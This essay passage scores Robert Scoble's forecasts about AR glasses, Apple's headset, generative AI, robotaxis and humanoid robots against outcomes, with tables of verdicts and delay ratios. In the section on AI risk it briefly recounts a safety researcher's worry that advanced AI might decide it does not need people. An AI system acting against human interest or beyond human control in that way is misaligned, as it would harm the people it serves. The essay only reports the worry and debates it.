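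This is an unusually good account of a forecasting error, and better than anything Kurzweil or Zitron offered when challenged. Nearly everyone Scoble listened to was already committed to AR, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions, especially as they had all seen the same kind of laboratory demonstration. Gruber avoided the mistake by looking at a picture of a battery, while Scoble's access to companies, which might have made him better informed, made him more confident in it.

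Scoble changed his timetable less than the diagnosis justified. He pushed back his forecast for Apple's serious entry into AR from two years away to "four or more," but still believed Apple would bring the technology to the masses.

### Was he just early?

Bernoff, a former technology analyst, had edited *The Fourth Transformation*. He admired the confession but rejected its conclusion, writing that Scoble was not wrong but "just early." He thought AR would arrive about a year later than the book had predicted, and that the phone Scoble had imagined was in Apple's laboratories and might appear in 2018.

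It did not appear in 2018 or in any year since. Bernoff corrected far too little for Scoble's optimism, perhaps because he had drawn much of his own view of AR from the book.

Calling a forecast "early" requires a limit on how late the event can arrive. Without one, a forecaster can call any prediction of something possible early indefinitely. One reasonable limit is a delay ratio of 2, so that a forecast for two years ahead counts as early if the event arrives within four. The exact number is arbitrary but generous to the forecaster, since a start-up that raised enough money for two years would already be in serious trouble by the fourth.

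Under that rule, the deadline was early 2019 for the transparent iPhone and 2024 for the forecast that most people would wear mixed-reality glasses. Both forecasts failed. The deadline for the claim that glasses would overtake phones by 2025 is 2034, but a forecast counts as late only if there is measurable progress toward it, and phones still dominate.

Bernoff appealed to Amara's law, the saying that people expect too much change soon and too little later, which is the habit Tetlock described. The law describes Scoble's mistake well but doesn't excuse it, since anyone who knows the law can allow for it by choosing later dates.

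A better defence is that people with far more information made similar mistakes. Ball (2023) recalls in *Why VR/AR Gets Farther Away as It Comes Into Focus* that Google once suggested annual sales of Glass could reach tens of millions by 2015, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, repeatedly said in 2015 and 2016 that normal-looking AR glasses would arrive within a decade. The engineering proved harder than almost anyone in the industry expected. Still, Scoble expected most of the population to be wearing the glasses within three or four years, while Zuckerberg expected only that they would exist within about ten.

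### The Infinite Retina

Scoble's 2020 book with Irena Cronin covers more ground and is more careful about dates. Scoble and Cronin use "spatial computing" to cover AR, VR, robots, self-driving cars and the AI behind them. In the opening chapter, *Prime Directive*, they predict that computing will move from phones to devices worn on the face during the 2020s, so the forecast period runs to the end of 2029.

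Other forecasts are harder to judge. After describing inventions for farmers, fly fishermen and business people, Cronin and Scoble write that "we will all use" them "by 2030, or most likely by 2025." Not everyone was using them by 2025, but the 2030 deadline has not yet passed. They also expected the computing inside headsets to shrink to "a fraction" of its size and screens to become much sharper by 2025. Screens did improve, but "a fraction" is too vague to test.

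A second edition came out in February 2025. Fink (2025), who writes about AR and VR, had been inspired by *The Fourth Transformation* to write his own book. He enjoyed the new edition but winced at the statement that mobile phones "will soon give way to headsets," and admitted that he used to say such things himself. Scoble was still making the forecast eight years after *The Fourth Transformation*, but he no longer gave a date for it.

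### Before and after Vision Pro

Apple finally released a headset in February 2024. The Vision Pro covers the eyes like ski goggles and uses cameras to show the wearer's surroundings, with apps and films overlaid on them. It started at $3,499, according to PhoneArena's launch report, *It's June 2007 all over again* (2024).

Scoble had been forecasting Apple's headset for years. In July 2021 he said that the company would unveil a VR headset at its developer conference in June 2022, along with plans for a new iPod that would be "a huge deal for Christmas." AppleInsider called the rumour highly questionable and quoted his own follow-up: "Consider anything I say about Apple as untrustworthy. But it is informed." Apple never released the new iPod, and the headset came a year later than he had predicted. The timing was a reasonable error, since the well-regarded analyst Ming-Chi Kuo had also expected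 a launch in 2022.

In September 2023, after Apple had announced the Vision Pro but before it went on sale, Scoble told the hosts of Behind The Bots that he and Cronin had been "three years ahead of Apple." He thought the headset would be better than any home television for watching films. He said that in five years it would shrink to a pair of glasses costing less than $1,000, and his listeners would be wearing AR glasses "because you're gonna have to." He expected phones to disappear in about a decade.

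He was more cautious in another interview from around the same time, Some Future Day's *The Threats & Opportunities of AI, VR, and Robotics*. He acknowledged that few of the world's eight billion people could afford a $3,500 computer, and predicted that most people would be wearing glasses in ten years rather than five.

Sales of the Vision Pro were small. Before the launch, analysts' first-year estimates ranged from 150,000 to 1 million units, according to *Apple bulls are bracing for a Tim Cook 'flex' moment* (Pastis, 2023). Six Pixels, a commentator's site, reported that Apple had cut its expected 2024 shipments from as many as 800,000 to between 400,000 and 450,000. Advisor Perspectives (2024) cited an estimate of $1 billion in sales for the fiscal year, about 0.25 per cent of Apple's projected revenue. For 2025, MacRumors reported an expectation of only 150,000 to 200,000 units, even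 with a faster chip. By May 2026, Ulanoff could not tell whether the product was dead, though he still considered it the coolest hardware Apple had built (*Praising and contemplating the future of the Apple Vision Pro*, 2026). Apple is now working on a revised headset for 2028, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's smart glasses predicted for 2027, upgraded Apple Vision Pro 2028* (2026).

Cheaper VR headsets did much better. Pastis notes that Meta (formerly Facebook) shipped 10 million Quest 2 headsets in the year after their release, and Fortune (2023) cites an analyst's estimate that Meta's headsets had reached 15 million in total by June 2022. That is a substantial market for a games machine, but tiny compared with the nearly two billion people who already used smartphones when *The Fourth Transformation* came out.

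### Glasses without AR

Meta and the eyewear brand Ray-Ban made the glasses that did sell. They have a camera, speakers, microphones and an AI assistant, but the standard model has no display. In Double Tap's *Robert Scoble Talks Wearables In 2025*, Scoble called them "the AI wearable that really stuck with everyday people" and contrasted their price of a few hundred dollars with the Vision Pro's $3,500. More than a million pairs had been sold, and the target was 5 million by the end of the year.

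Scoble had expected Apple to lead. In 2023 he argued that Meta was at a disadvantage because it had no phone to do the computing for its glasses and would have to run its AI in data centres, causing delays and privacy risks, but most buyers did not mind. He did foresee the importance of branding better than his critics. In the transparent iPhone post he wrote that people did not love Facebook enough to wear it on their faces, and that it would probably need another brand to sell glasses. Meta's success under the Ray-Ban name fits that remark well.

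In January 2014 Scoble said that smart glasses would be a big deal by 2020, and camera glasses satisfy that claim, several years late. They do not satisfy the larger forecast in *The Fourth Transformation*, which promised glasses that would fill the room with digital objects and replace the phone. Lasica noted, with some doubt, that its authors could not name a single task that a phone or computer would do better than a headset controlled by the eyes. Ray-Ban Meta glasses cannot show their wearer a shop's prices, a film or a spreadsheet. They are closer to a pair of headphones with a camera, and most owners use them with a phone.

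The numbers also fall short, since even 50 million pairs, ten times Meta's target, would equal about 2.5% of the number of smartphone users in 2016.

Scoble's forecast of glasses with displays was a clear success. In the same Double Tap interval he predicted that the next year would bring glasses with colour displays, cameras, microphones and AI. Meta released a pair in 2025 for $800, which he discussed in Double Tap's *Inside Meta's Connect 2025 Event with Robert Scoble*. He was forecasting only a year or so ahead, about technology that suppliers were already demonstrating, and his access to companies seems to have helped him at that range.

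### "A little bit ahead"

In early 2026 a podcast host asked Scoble how the predictions in his 2016 book, *The Fourth Transformation*, had turned out. Scoble admitted that glasses still hadn't "happened at scale," but then went through the chapters of his latest book, *The Infinite Retina* (2020), instead. So his verdict that he had been "a little bit ahead" six years ago and that the world was now catching up applies to the later book.

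The switch makes his record look better. The forecasts with firm dates are in the 2016 book, and he did not mention the claims about shoppers, films or glasses overtaking phones. He also graded *The Infinite Retina* by topic, counting a chapter as successful if something in its field was now happening. A forecaster can hardly fail by that standard, because companies are always doing something in transport, finance and virtual worlds. He and Israel had used a similar standard before. They said on the website of their consulting firm, Transformation Group, that all three of their joint books had "successfully argued" that technology was about to change business, although the third was then new.

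Scoble said wearing the Vision Pro was like wearing a scuba mask. The lightweight display glasses he had with him needed a cable to a phone or laptop for power and had no cameras, so they could not do AR. In 2017 he had told LSE Business Review that self-contained glasses would weigh three or four ounces within 18 months and that he would not be using a smartphone in four years. Nine years later he still had a phone and was still waiting for glasses that could display a virtual Formula One track on his coffee table.

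He nevertheless predicted that he and the host would each have a pair of Apple glasses in two years, and said Apple's should win the market. In July 2026 he posted that he expected most people to be wearing glasses by 2030, about four years away. In October 2016 he had estimated that this would take three to four years.

The Apple forecast may well come true. Apple plans to unveil its glasses in June 2027 and start shipping them by the end of that year, although delayed software makes both dates uncertain, according to Inquisitr's *Apple plans iPhone-tethered smart glasses for 2027, Bloomberg reports* (2026). Hess's *Apple reportedly delays smart glasses launch to late 2027* (2026) reports that Apple had meant to introduce them in 2026 but needed time to reconcile their AI functions with privacy. Chen's *Apple's smart glasses delay reportedly stems in part from major privacy concerns* (2026)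 adds that the team was considering several changes because of privacy concerns. In 2013 Scoble had dismissed worries about the camera on Glass.

If Apple keeps to its plan, its first glasses will arrive when Scoble predicted, but they won't be the product he has described since 2016. They will have no AR display, and their apps will run on a paired iPhone. Scoble acknowledged in 2023 that glasses would need a phone nearby for a while, but requiring an iPhone gives people another reason to keep one.

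### The forecasts scored

The delay ratios follow the same rules as those for Glass. When Scoble forecast something for the end of the current year, the forecast counts as allowing one year. His forecast of colour-display glasses comes from an undated interview, so its dates are approximate.

| Claim | Date | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple will release a transparent iPhone that works in an AR headset | October 2016 | End of 2017 | Apple has never released one | Wrong | At least 10 |
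| Most people will wear mixed-reality glasses | October 2016 | 2020 | Very few people wear them | Wrong | At least 2.5 |
| Everybody at a conference will wear smart glasses | November 2016 | 2018 | Smart glasses did not sell in the millions until the mid-2020s | Wrong | At least 5 |
| More people will use mixed-reality glasses than phones | December 2016 | 2025 | Phones still dominate | Wrong | At least 1.1 |
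| Shoppers will overwhelmingly wear headsets | December 2016 | 2025 | Shoppers still use phones | Wrong | At least 1.1 |
| Films not made for VR will survive only in minor categories | December 2016 | 2021 | Cinemas still show ordinary films | Wrong | At least 2 |
| Apple and Carl Zeiss will release AR glasses | Early 2017 | End of 2017 | They released none | Wrong | At least 9 |
| Scoble will stop using a smartphone | May 2017 | 2021 | He still had one in 2026 | Wrong | At least 2.3 |
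| Computing will move from the phone to the face | 2020 | End of 2029 | Phones still dominate | Not yet due | None |
| Apple will unveil a headset | July 2021 | June 2022 | Apple unveiled the Vision Pro in June 2023 | Right direction but late | 2 |
| A new iPod will be a huge deal for Christmas | July 2021 | End of 2022 | Apple released no new iPod | Wrong | At least 5 |
| Listeners will be wearing AR glasses, at under $1,000 a pair | September 2023 | 2028 | Meta sells display glasses for $800, but few people own them | Not yet due | None |
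| Glasses will replace phones | September 2023 | 2033 | Phones still dominate | Not yet due | None |
| Phones will soon give way to headsets | February 2025 | None | The authors gave no date | Too vague to score | None |
| Glasses with colour displays, cameras and AI will appear | About 2025 | 2026 | Meta released a pair in 2025 | Right | At most 1 |
| Scoble and a podcast host will have Apple glasses | Early 2026 | Early 2028 | Apple aims to ship by the end of 2027 | Not yet due | None |
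| Most people will wear glasses | July 2026 | 2030 | Only a small minority wear smart glasses | Not yet due | None |

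## Generative AI, driverless cars and robots, 2022 to 2026

Scoble came to generative AI through augmented reality. In *Scouting the AI Revolution*, a March 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had been watching AI because it would supply what people saw in their glasses. By then he was following 38,000 people in the field on Twitter. Most of his AI forecasts come from interviews like this one, where he often made several in a single answer.

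### What he said about GPT-4

On 20 August 2022 Scoble tweeted that a friend had access to GPT-4, the model OpenAI was preparing to succeed GPT-3. The friend had signed a non-disclosure agreement and was about to tell him everything when he "remembered who he was talking to." Analytics India Magazine's *GPT-4 is Almost Here, And it Looks Better than Anything Else* treated the story as anecdotal evidence, perhaps influenced by excitement. The story was plausible, since OpenAI later disclosed that GPT-4 had finished training that month. But Scoble gave no release date or measure of performance that later events could have proved wrong.

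Other people made riskier forecasts. Romero (2022) reported in *GPT-4 Rumors From Silicon Valley* that the model would probably come out between December 2022 and February 2023. It came out on 14 March 2023, two weeks after that window. Another rumour was that GPT-4 would handle only text, but it also accepted images.

GPT-4 was clearly better than its predecessor. BigDATAwire's *Media Roundup GPT-4's Big Debut* (2023) reported that it scored 1410 on the SAT, the American college entrance test, a gain of 150 points. Nearly everyone had expected an improvement. Even Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, expected something big, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is just a taste of a "monster" GPT-4 says Gary Marcus*.

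### "Better and cheaper"

On a podcast in early 2026, Scoble predicted that AI would get "better and cheaper over time." That September, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test was about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and fell to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

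Scoble was right, but he deserves little credit because, as he said himself, it was "a pretty easy prediction to make". Suppose he was 99% sure and a typical observer was 95% sure. Their Brier scores would be 0.0001 and 0.0025, too close to show that he knew anything the observer didn't. If he had said 70% when most people said 30%, the gap would have been much larger, with scores of 0.09 and 0.49.

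Scoble also did not say how fast the price would fall. If it falls 13-fold a year, a job that costs $2,200 today will cost about $1 in three years. Someone who expected the price to fall by only a tenth over the same period could claim to have been as right as he was.

### Code, agents and AGI

His best AI forecast was about programming. In September 2023 he told Behind The Bots that AI halved the time programmers needed but still wrote a lot of buggy code. He extended the trend and expected AI to be "pretty damn good at writing code" in two or three years. The forecast was correct. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude had moved a program of about 535,000 lines into another language in 11 days. Scoble, who is not a software engineer, has used AI to build a tool that analyses posts on X. He said it cost about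 $2,000, mostly in data fees, and would have cost $100,000 two years earlier.

Scoble had explained in March 2023 that his method was to judge AI by how fast it was improving, not by how good it was at the time. "How many more updates do you need before it's perfect?" he asked about ChatGPT. In the same interview he predicted that Apple would release a rebuilt Siri in June 2023, and that by Christmas people would be able to ask a 3D environment to become the Taj Mahal. Apple released no such Siri, and by September Scoble thought it was probably two years away. In August 2025 Google announced Genie 3, which generates worlds to explore from a written description.

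Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as researching a subject or answering email. Scoble told The Agentic Insider in July 2025 that most people had never heard of them and would see their power only once they had glasses, in four or five years. That deadline has not passed, but the link with glasses already looks doubtful, and his attachment to them may for once have made him too cautious. By early 2026 he was describing enthusiasts who ran agents on small desktop computers and connected them to cryptocurrency wallets.

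Scoble has made no known forecast of AGI that can be scored. In six long interviews between 2023 and 2026, he neither defined AGI nor gave a date for it. He may have made one on X, where by his own count he once published 64 posts in a day. He came closest in September 2023, when Behind The Bots asked what AI would be unable to do for a long time. He found it hard to say what it wouldn't do in five years: "I assume it'll do almost everything."

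AGI can mean several things. *When is AGI coming?* (Keegan and Molla, 2025) contrasts OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with Elon Musk's, AI smarter than the smartest human. An AI could meet OpenAI's definition in 2028 without meeting Musk's.

In July 2025, Scoble said the "singularity" was about 20 years away. The word usually means runaway growth in machine intelligence, but he uses it to mean people merging with AI through devices that read from and write to the brain.

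### Driverless cars

In March 2023 Scoble had a Tesla with Full Self-Driving, software that steers and brakes while the owner supervises. It drove him to Santa Cruz along a winding road at 55 miles an hour, more smoothly than he could have. He thought it already drove better than people, and that another four to twelve quarterly updates, over one to three years, would prove this to the world.

The three years ended in March 2026. Shortly before then, Scoble was still complaining that people argued with him about giving up driving. He now expected it to be "obvious to everybody" by the end of the year that robotaxis were superior.

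One owner's trips could never have settled the matter. Scoble puts deaths on American roads at 40,000 a year. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, which works out to about one death for every 75 million miles. A person who drives 15,000 miles a year would need 5,000 years to cover that distance. Supervision also makes the car's failures easy to miss, because an owner who takes over just before a crash remembers an uneventful trip.

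Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has much better evidence. In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's finding that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*). Waymo did the analysis itself, and the mileage is too small to reveal much about deaths, since human drivers would have had only three or four over that distance at the national rate. But injuries are far more common, and 82% is a very large difference.

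Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. But on 11 November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A week later its cars were still running on city streets. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

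Tesla's much younger service opened in Austin in June 2025 with employees riding along as safety monitors, and in early 2026 Scoble still described it as "starting up." Privately owned Teslas have covered far more miles than Waymo's cars, but their owners were ready to intervene, so those miles do not show how safely a Tesla drives alone. The best support for Scoble's case therefore comes from Waymo, although he has put more faith in Tesla. He plans to buy a Cybercab, Tesla's car without a steering wheel, and have it earn money by driving his neighbours around.

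Scoble has misjudged this industry before. In 2023 he said on Some Future Day that children in San Francisco "never die" because the city had autonomous cars, and named Waymo and General Motors' Cruise as the companies running them. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and California suspended the company's driverless permit. General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

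Scoble made his boldest claim in AI Biz Hour's *Robert Scoble on AI Agents, Autonomous Tech, and Our Rapidly Approaching Future* (2024): "Tesla and Waymo are going to take over next year." He also expected them to wipe out Uber over three or four years. The newsletter is dated May 2024 but discusses products from 2025, so he probably spoke in May 2025 and meant 2026 by "next year." By his count, Uber has 7 million drivers. Even if each gave only one ride a day, Uber would provide about a hundred times as many rides as Waymo.

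Scoble relies heavily on Waymo customers, who tell him they will never buy a car again. As with the show of hands for Google Glass, the people answering aren't committing to anything. They have also already chosen to use Waymo, which is available in only a few cities.

In July 2026 Scoble posted on X that almost all of America would be reachable by autonomous car by July 2030. The date is clear, but "reachable" could mean that robotaxis will serve almost every address, or only that a privately owned car will be able to drive itself there. For the first, robotaxi companies would have to serve thinly populated places where few people need a ride, and use the freeways that Waymo withdrew from four months after his forecast. The second depends on how soon carmakers can sell cars that need no supervision. Earlier in 2026 he had said it would take five to ten years for every car to have the technology.

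### The robot at the front door

Scoble likes to describe a humanoid robot that delivers a pizza and then offers to come in and do the dishes. In March 2023 he thought it was around four years away, which meant about 2027. A few months later he told Some Future Day that he expected it in 2025, or "maybe" 2026, because Tesla had shown a driving system that learned by watching videos. By July 2025 Chinese robot makers had told him that a truly general humanoid was about seven years off, or about 2032. In early 2026 he put it at four or five years, which meant about 2030 or 2031.

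Tesla's driving system was a poor reason for Scoble to bring forward his date for household robots. A car mostly has to steer, control its speed and avoid touching anything, while a household robot has to handle wet plates, zips and other people's belongings. Scoble also expected the price to fall below $5,000 if Tesla made ten million robots a year, but Tesla could sell that many only if they already worked well.

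Humanoid robots are making progress. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, though this was a proof of concept on a repetitive task. The same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* that the best general-purpose language model had completed 61 of 100 test episodes with a simulated humanoid.

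Even a 96% success rate on each step would not be enough in a kitchen. A robot with that rate would finish a 20-step chore without a mistake only 44% of the time.

### Hats, implants and virtual companions

In July 2025 Scoble described a hat with 70,000 sensors that would read brain signals from outside the skull. Its makers said it was two years away and would cost about $500. Scoble, whose own AR forecasts had been too optimistic, said everybody underestimates how long such things take and suggested four years and $1,000 instead.

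In early 2026 Scoble still said the hat was two years away, and he no longer made the correction. He now said the wearer would only have to think of a Diet Coke for a robot to bring one. That would also require a household robot, which he said in the same interview was four or five years away.

Scoble's target date for virtual companions also moved later. In July 2025 he expected millions of digital assistants, some with cloned voices and bodies, within 18 months. In early 2026 he again gave 18 months, this time for virtual beings that would appear to sit in the next chair and talk. The two products differ somewhat, and neither deadline has passed. He also expected OpenAI to release a small camera device during 2026, and less than four weeks of the year remain.

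He is less consistent about brain implants. AI Biz Hour quotes him telling listeners that in ten years they would have a Neuralink, the implant made by Musk's company. In July 2025 he thought most people would wait about 15 years, because the surgery can kill.

One near-term forecast did come true. Scoble said that in October 2025 Meta would announce an armband that reads the electrical signals passing to the fingers. Meta announced it in September, a year after showing a prototype.

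### Jobs and the risks of AI

Scoble has called AI "scary" because it threatens jobs and could leave Musk owning almost everything. In 2023 he predicted that nobody would have a job driving a car in 20 years, and complained that politicians were doing nothing to prepare. He wanted a retraining programme like the GI Bill, which paid for American veterans' education, and a debate about a guaranteed minimum income.

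By 2025 Scoble was predicting the end of middle managers, but he gave no date. AI Biz Hour paired this prediction with McKinsey research suggesting that the nature of work would change more than the number of jobs. In early 2026 he was concerned about young software engineers looking for a first job, but he expected many people to start small companies. He described a California dental practice where sales and staff morale rose after it automated its phones and billing. This is a single success story, and a business that grows by automating may take work from competitors he did not visit.

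Scoble began to worry about the larger danger during a ten-hour flight beside an AI safety researcher who "freaked me out," he recalled in 2023. The researcher said that AI was already better than surgeons at spotting tumours in scans, and asked what would happen after many more such advances, when it might decide that it did not need people. Scoble named his show *Unaligned* after this conversation.

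He still opposed stopping AI development, because he expected China to continue and gain a more productive economy. A Volkswagen employee had told him that German law prevented the company from recording its workers for AI to study, while Chinese factories already recorded theirs. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, replied that better relations with China might make an agreement on safety easier. Scoble's argument assumes that no such agreement is possible. In 2025 he added that no regulator could control people who build small models in their basements. He also feared that AI glasses would be addictive and that a brain implant could take away its owner's free will, and said he didn't have the answers.

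In July 2026 he wrote on X that he was "not worried" after a week with people who build AI models. In that week he could see whether the builders take safety seriously, what they test and what they expect to release next, and it would have been alarming if he had found them frightened.

Their calm is weaker evidence. People who think the work is too dangerous tend to avoid or leave such jobs, so those who remain would probably seem calm whether or not the danger was real. Also, the researcher on the plane was worried about much more capable systems, perhaps 20 years away, which nobody can observe in a laboratory today. Scoble became frightened after ten hours with a worried man, then stopped worrying after spending a week with confident people. He had trusted people committed to AR in much the same way in 2016. He also advises investors and founders, and says he wants to help "this future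 happen faster."

### Better judgement or faster technology?

Scoble's AI record is somewhat better than his AR record, mainly because of his forecast about code. Most of the difference is due to the technology improving faster. In March 2023 he reasoned that ChatGPT, Siri, virtual worlds, Teslas and robots were all improving quickly, so they would all soon be excellent. That reasoning worked for software that writes text and code, which improved even faster than many specialists expected, but much less well for machines that have to move safely among people. If his judgement had improved, he would have allowed more time for those machines from the start.

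Scoble has shown some signs of learning. He doubled the hat makers' estimate in 2025, and in early 2026 he warned that Musk's dates tend to be too early. But he still draws sweeping conclusions from a single demonstration. After a 20-year-old showed him AI software that designed a skyscraper and tested it for earthquakes and wind in under 20 minutes, he declared that Autodesk, which makes design software for architects, "is dead" and would disappear over the next decade.

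In July 2025, The Agentic Insider asked Scoble for one prediction he had got completely wrong. He named none and said that all his books had "properly predicted decade long changes." In 2017, he had answered a similar question with a long list of his mistakes about the iPhone.

### The forecasts scored

Forecasts that expire on 31 December 2026 count as "not yet due". They include the complete automation of the world's machine shops, which will not happen in the remaining weeks. The forecast of a pizza-delivering humanoid counts as "late" for now, measured from the 2025 date. If the robot has not arrived by the end of 2027, the forecast's delay ratio will pass 2 and the verdict will change to "wrong".

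| Claim | Date | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend has access to GPT-4 but can't discuss it | August 2022 | None | Scoble gave no date or measure | Too vague to score | None |
| Apple will release a rebuilt Siri | March 2023 | June 2023 | Apple did not release one that year or in the next two | Wrong | At least 3 |
| People will talk to 3D worlds that change on request | March 2023 | Christmas 2023 | Google announced Genie 3 in August 2025 | Right direction but late | 2 |
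| Teslas will prove that they drive better than any human | March 2023 | March 2026 | Tesla had started a robotaxi service, but Scoble was still arguing the point | Right direction but late | At least 1 |
| A humanoid robot will deliver pizza and do chores | Mid-2023 | 2025, "maybe" 2026 | Humanoids have packed parts in a factory trial | Right direction but late | At least 1.5 |
| AI will be very good at writing code | September 2023 | 2026 | One engineer and Claude converted 535,000 lines in 11 days | Right | At most 1 |
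| AI will do almost everything | September 2023 | 2028 | He did not define "almost everything" | Too vague to score | None |
| Nobody will have a job driving a car | Mid-2023 | 2043 | People still drive for a living | Not yet due | None |
| Tesla and Waymo will take over | Probably May 2025 | End of 2026 | Waymo gives far fewer rides than Uber | Not yet due | None |
| Machine shops will be completely automated | Probably May 2025 | End of 2026 | Factory humanoids are still at the trial stage | Not yet due | None |
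| Robotaxis will wipe out Uber | Probably May 2025 | 2029 | Waymo gives half a million rides a week | Not yet due | None |
| Meta will announce an armband that reads nerve signals | July 2025 | October 2025 | Meta announced it in September 2025 | Right | At most 1 |
| Autodesk will die | July 2025 | 2035 | Most of the decade remains | Not yet due | None |
| AI will get better and cheaper | Early 2026 | Early 2029 | Costs have been falling about 13-fold a year | Right | At most 1 |
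| The superiority of robotaxis will be obvious to everybody | Early 2026 | End of 2026 | He gave no measure | Too vague to score | None |
| OpenAI will release a camera device | Early 2026 | End of 2026 | Less than four weeks remain | Not yet due | None |
| Lifelike virtual companions will arrive | Early 2026 | Mid-2027 | He had seen them only in laboratories | Not yet due | None |
| A hat will read its wearer's thoughts | Early 2026 | Early 2028 | He had seen a prototype | Not yet due | None |
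| General-purpose humanoid robots will arrive | Early 2026 | About 2031 | The best language model passed 61 of 100 simulated tests | Not yet due | None |
| Autonomous cars will reach almost all of America | July 2026 | July 2030 | Waymo has paused driverless freeway rides | Not yet due | None |
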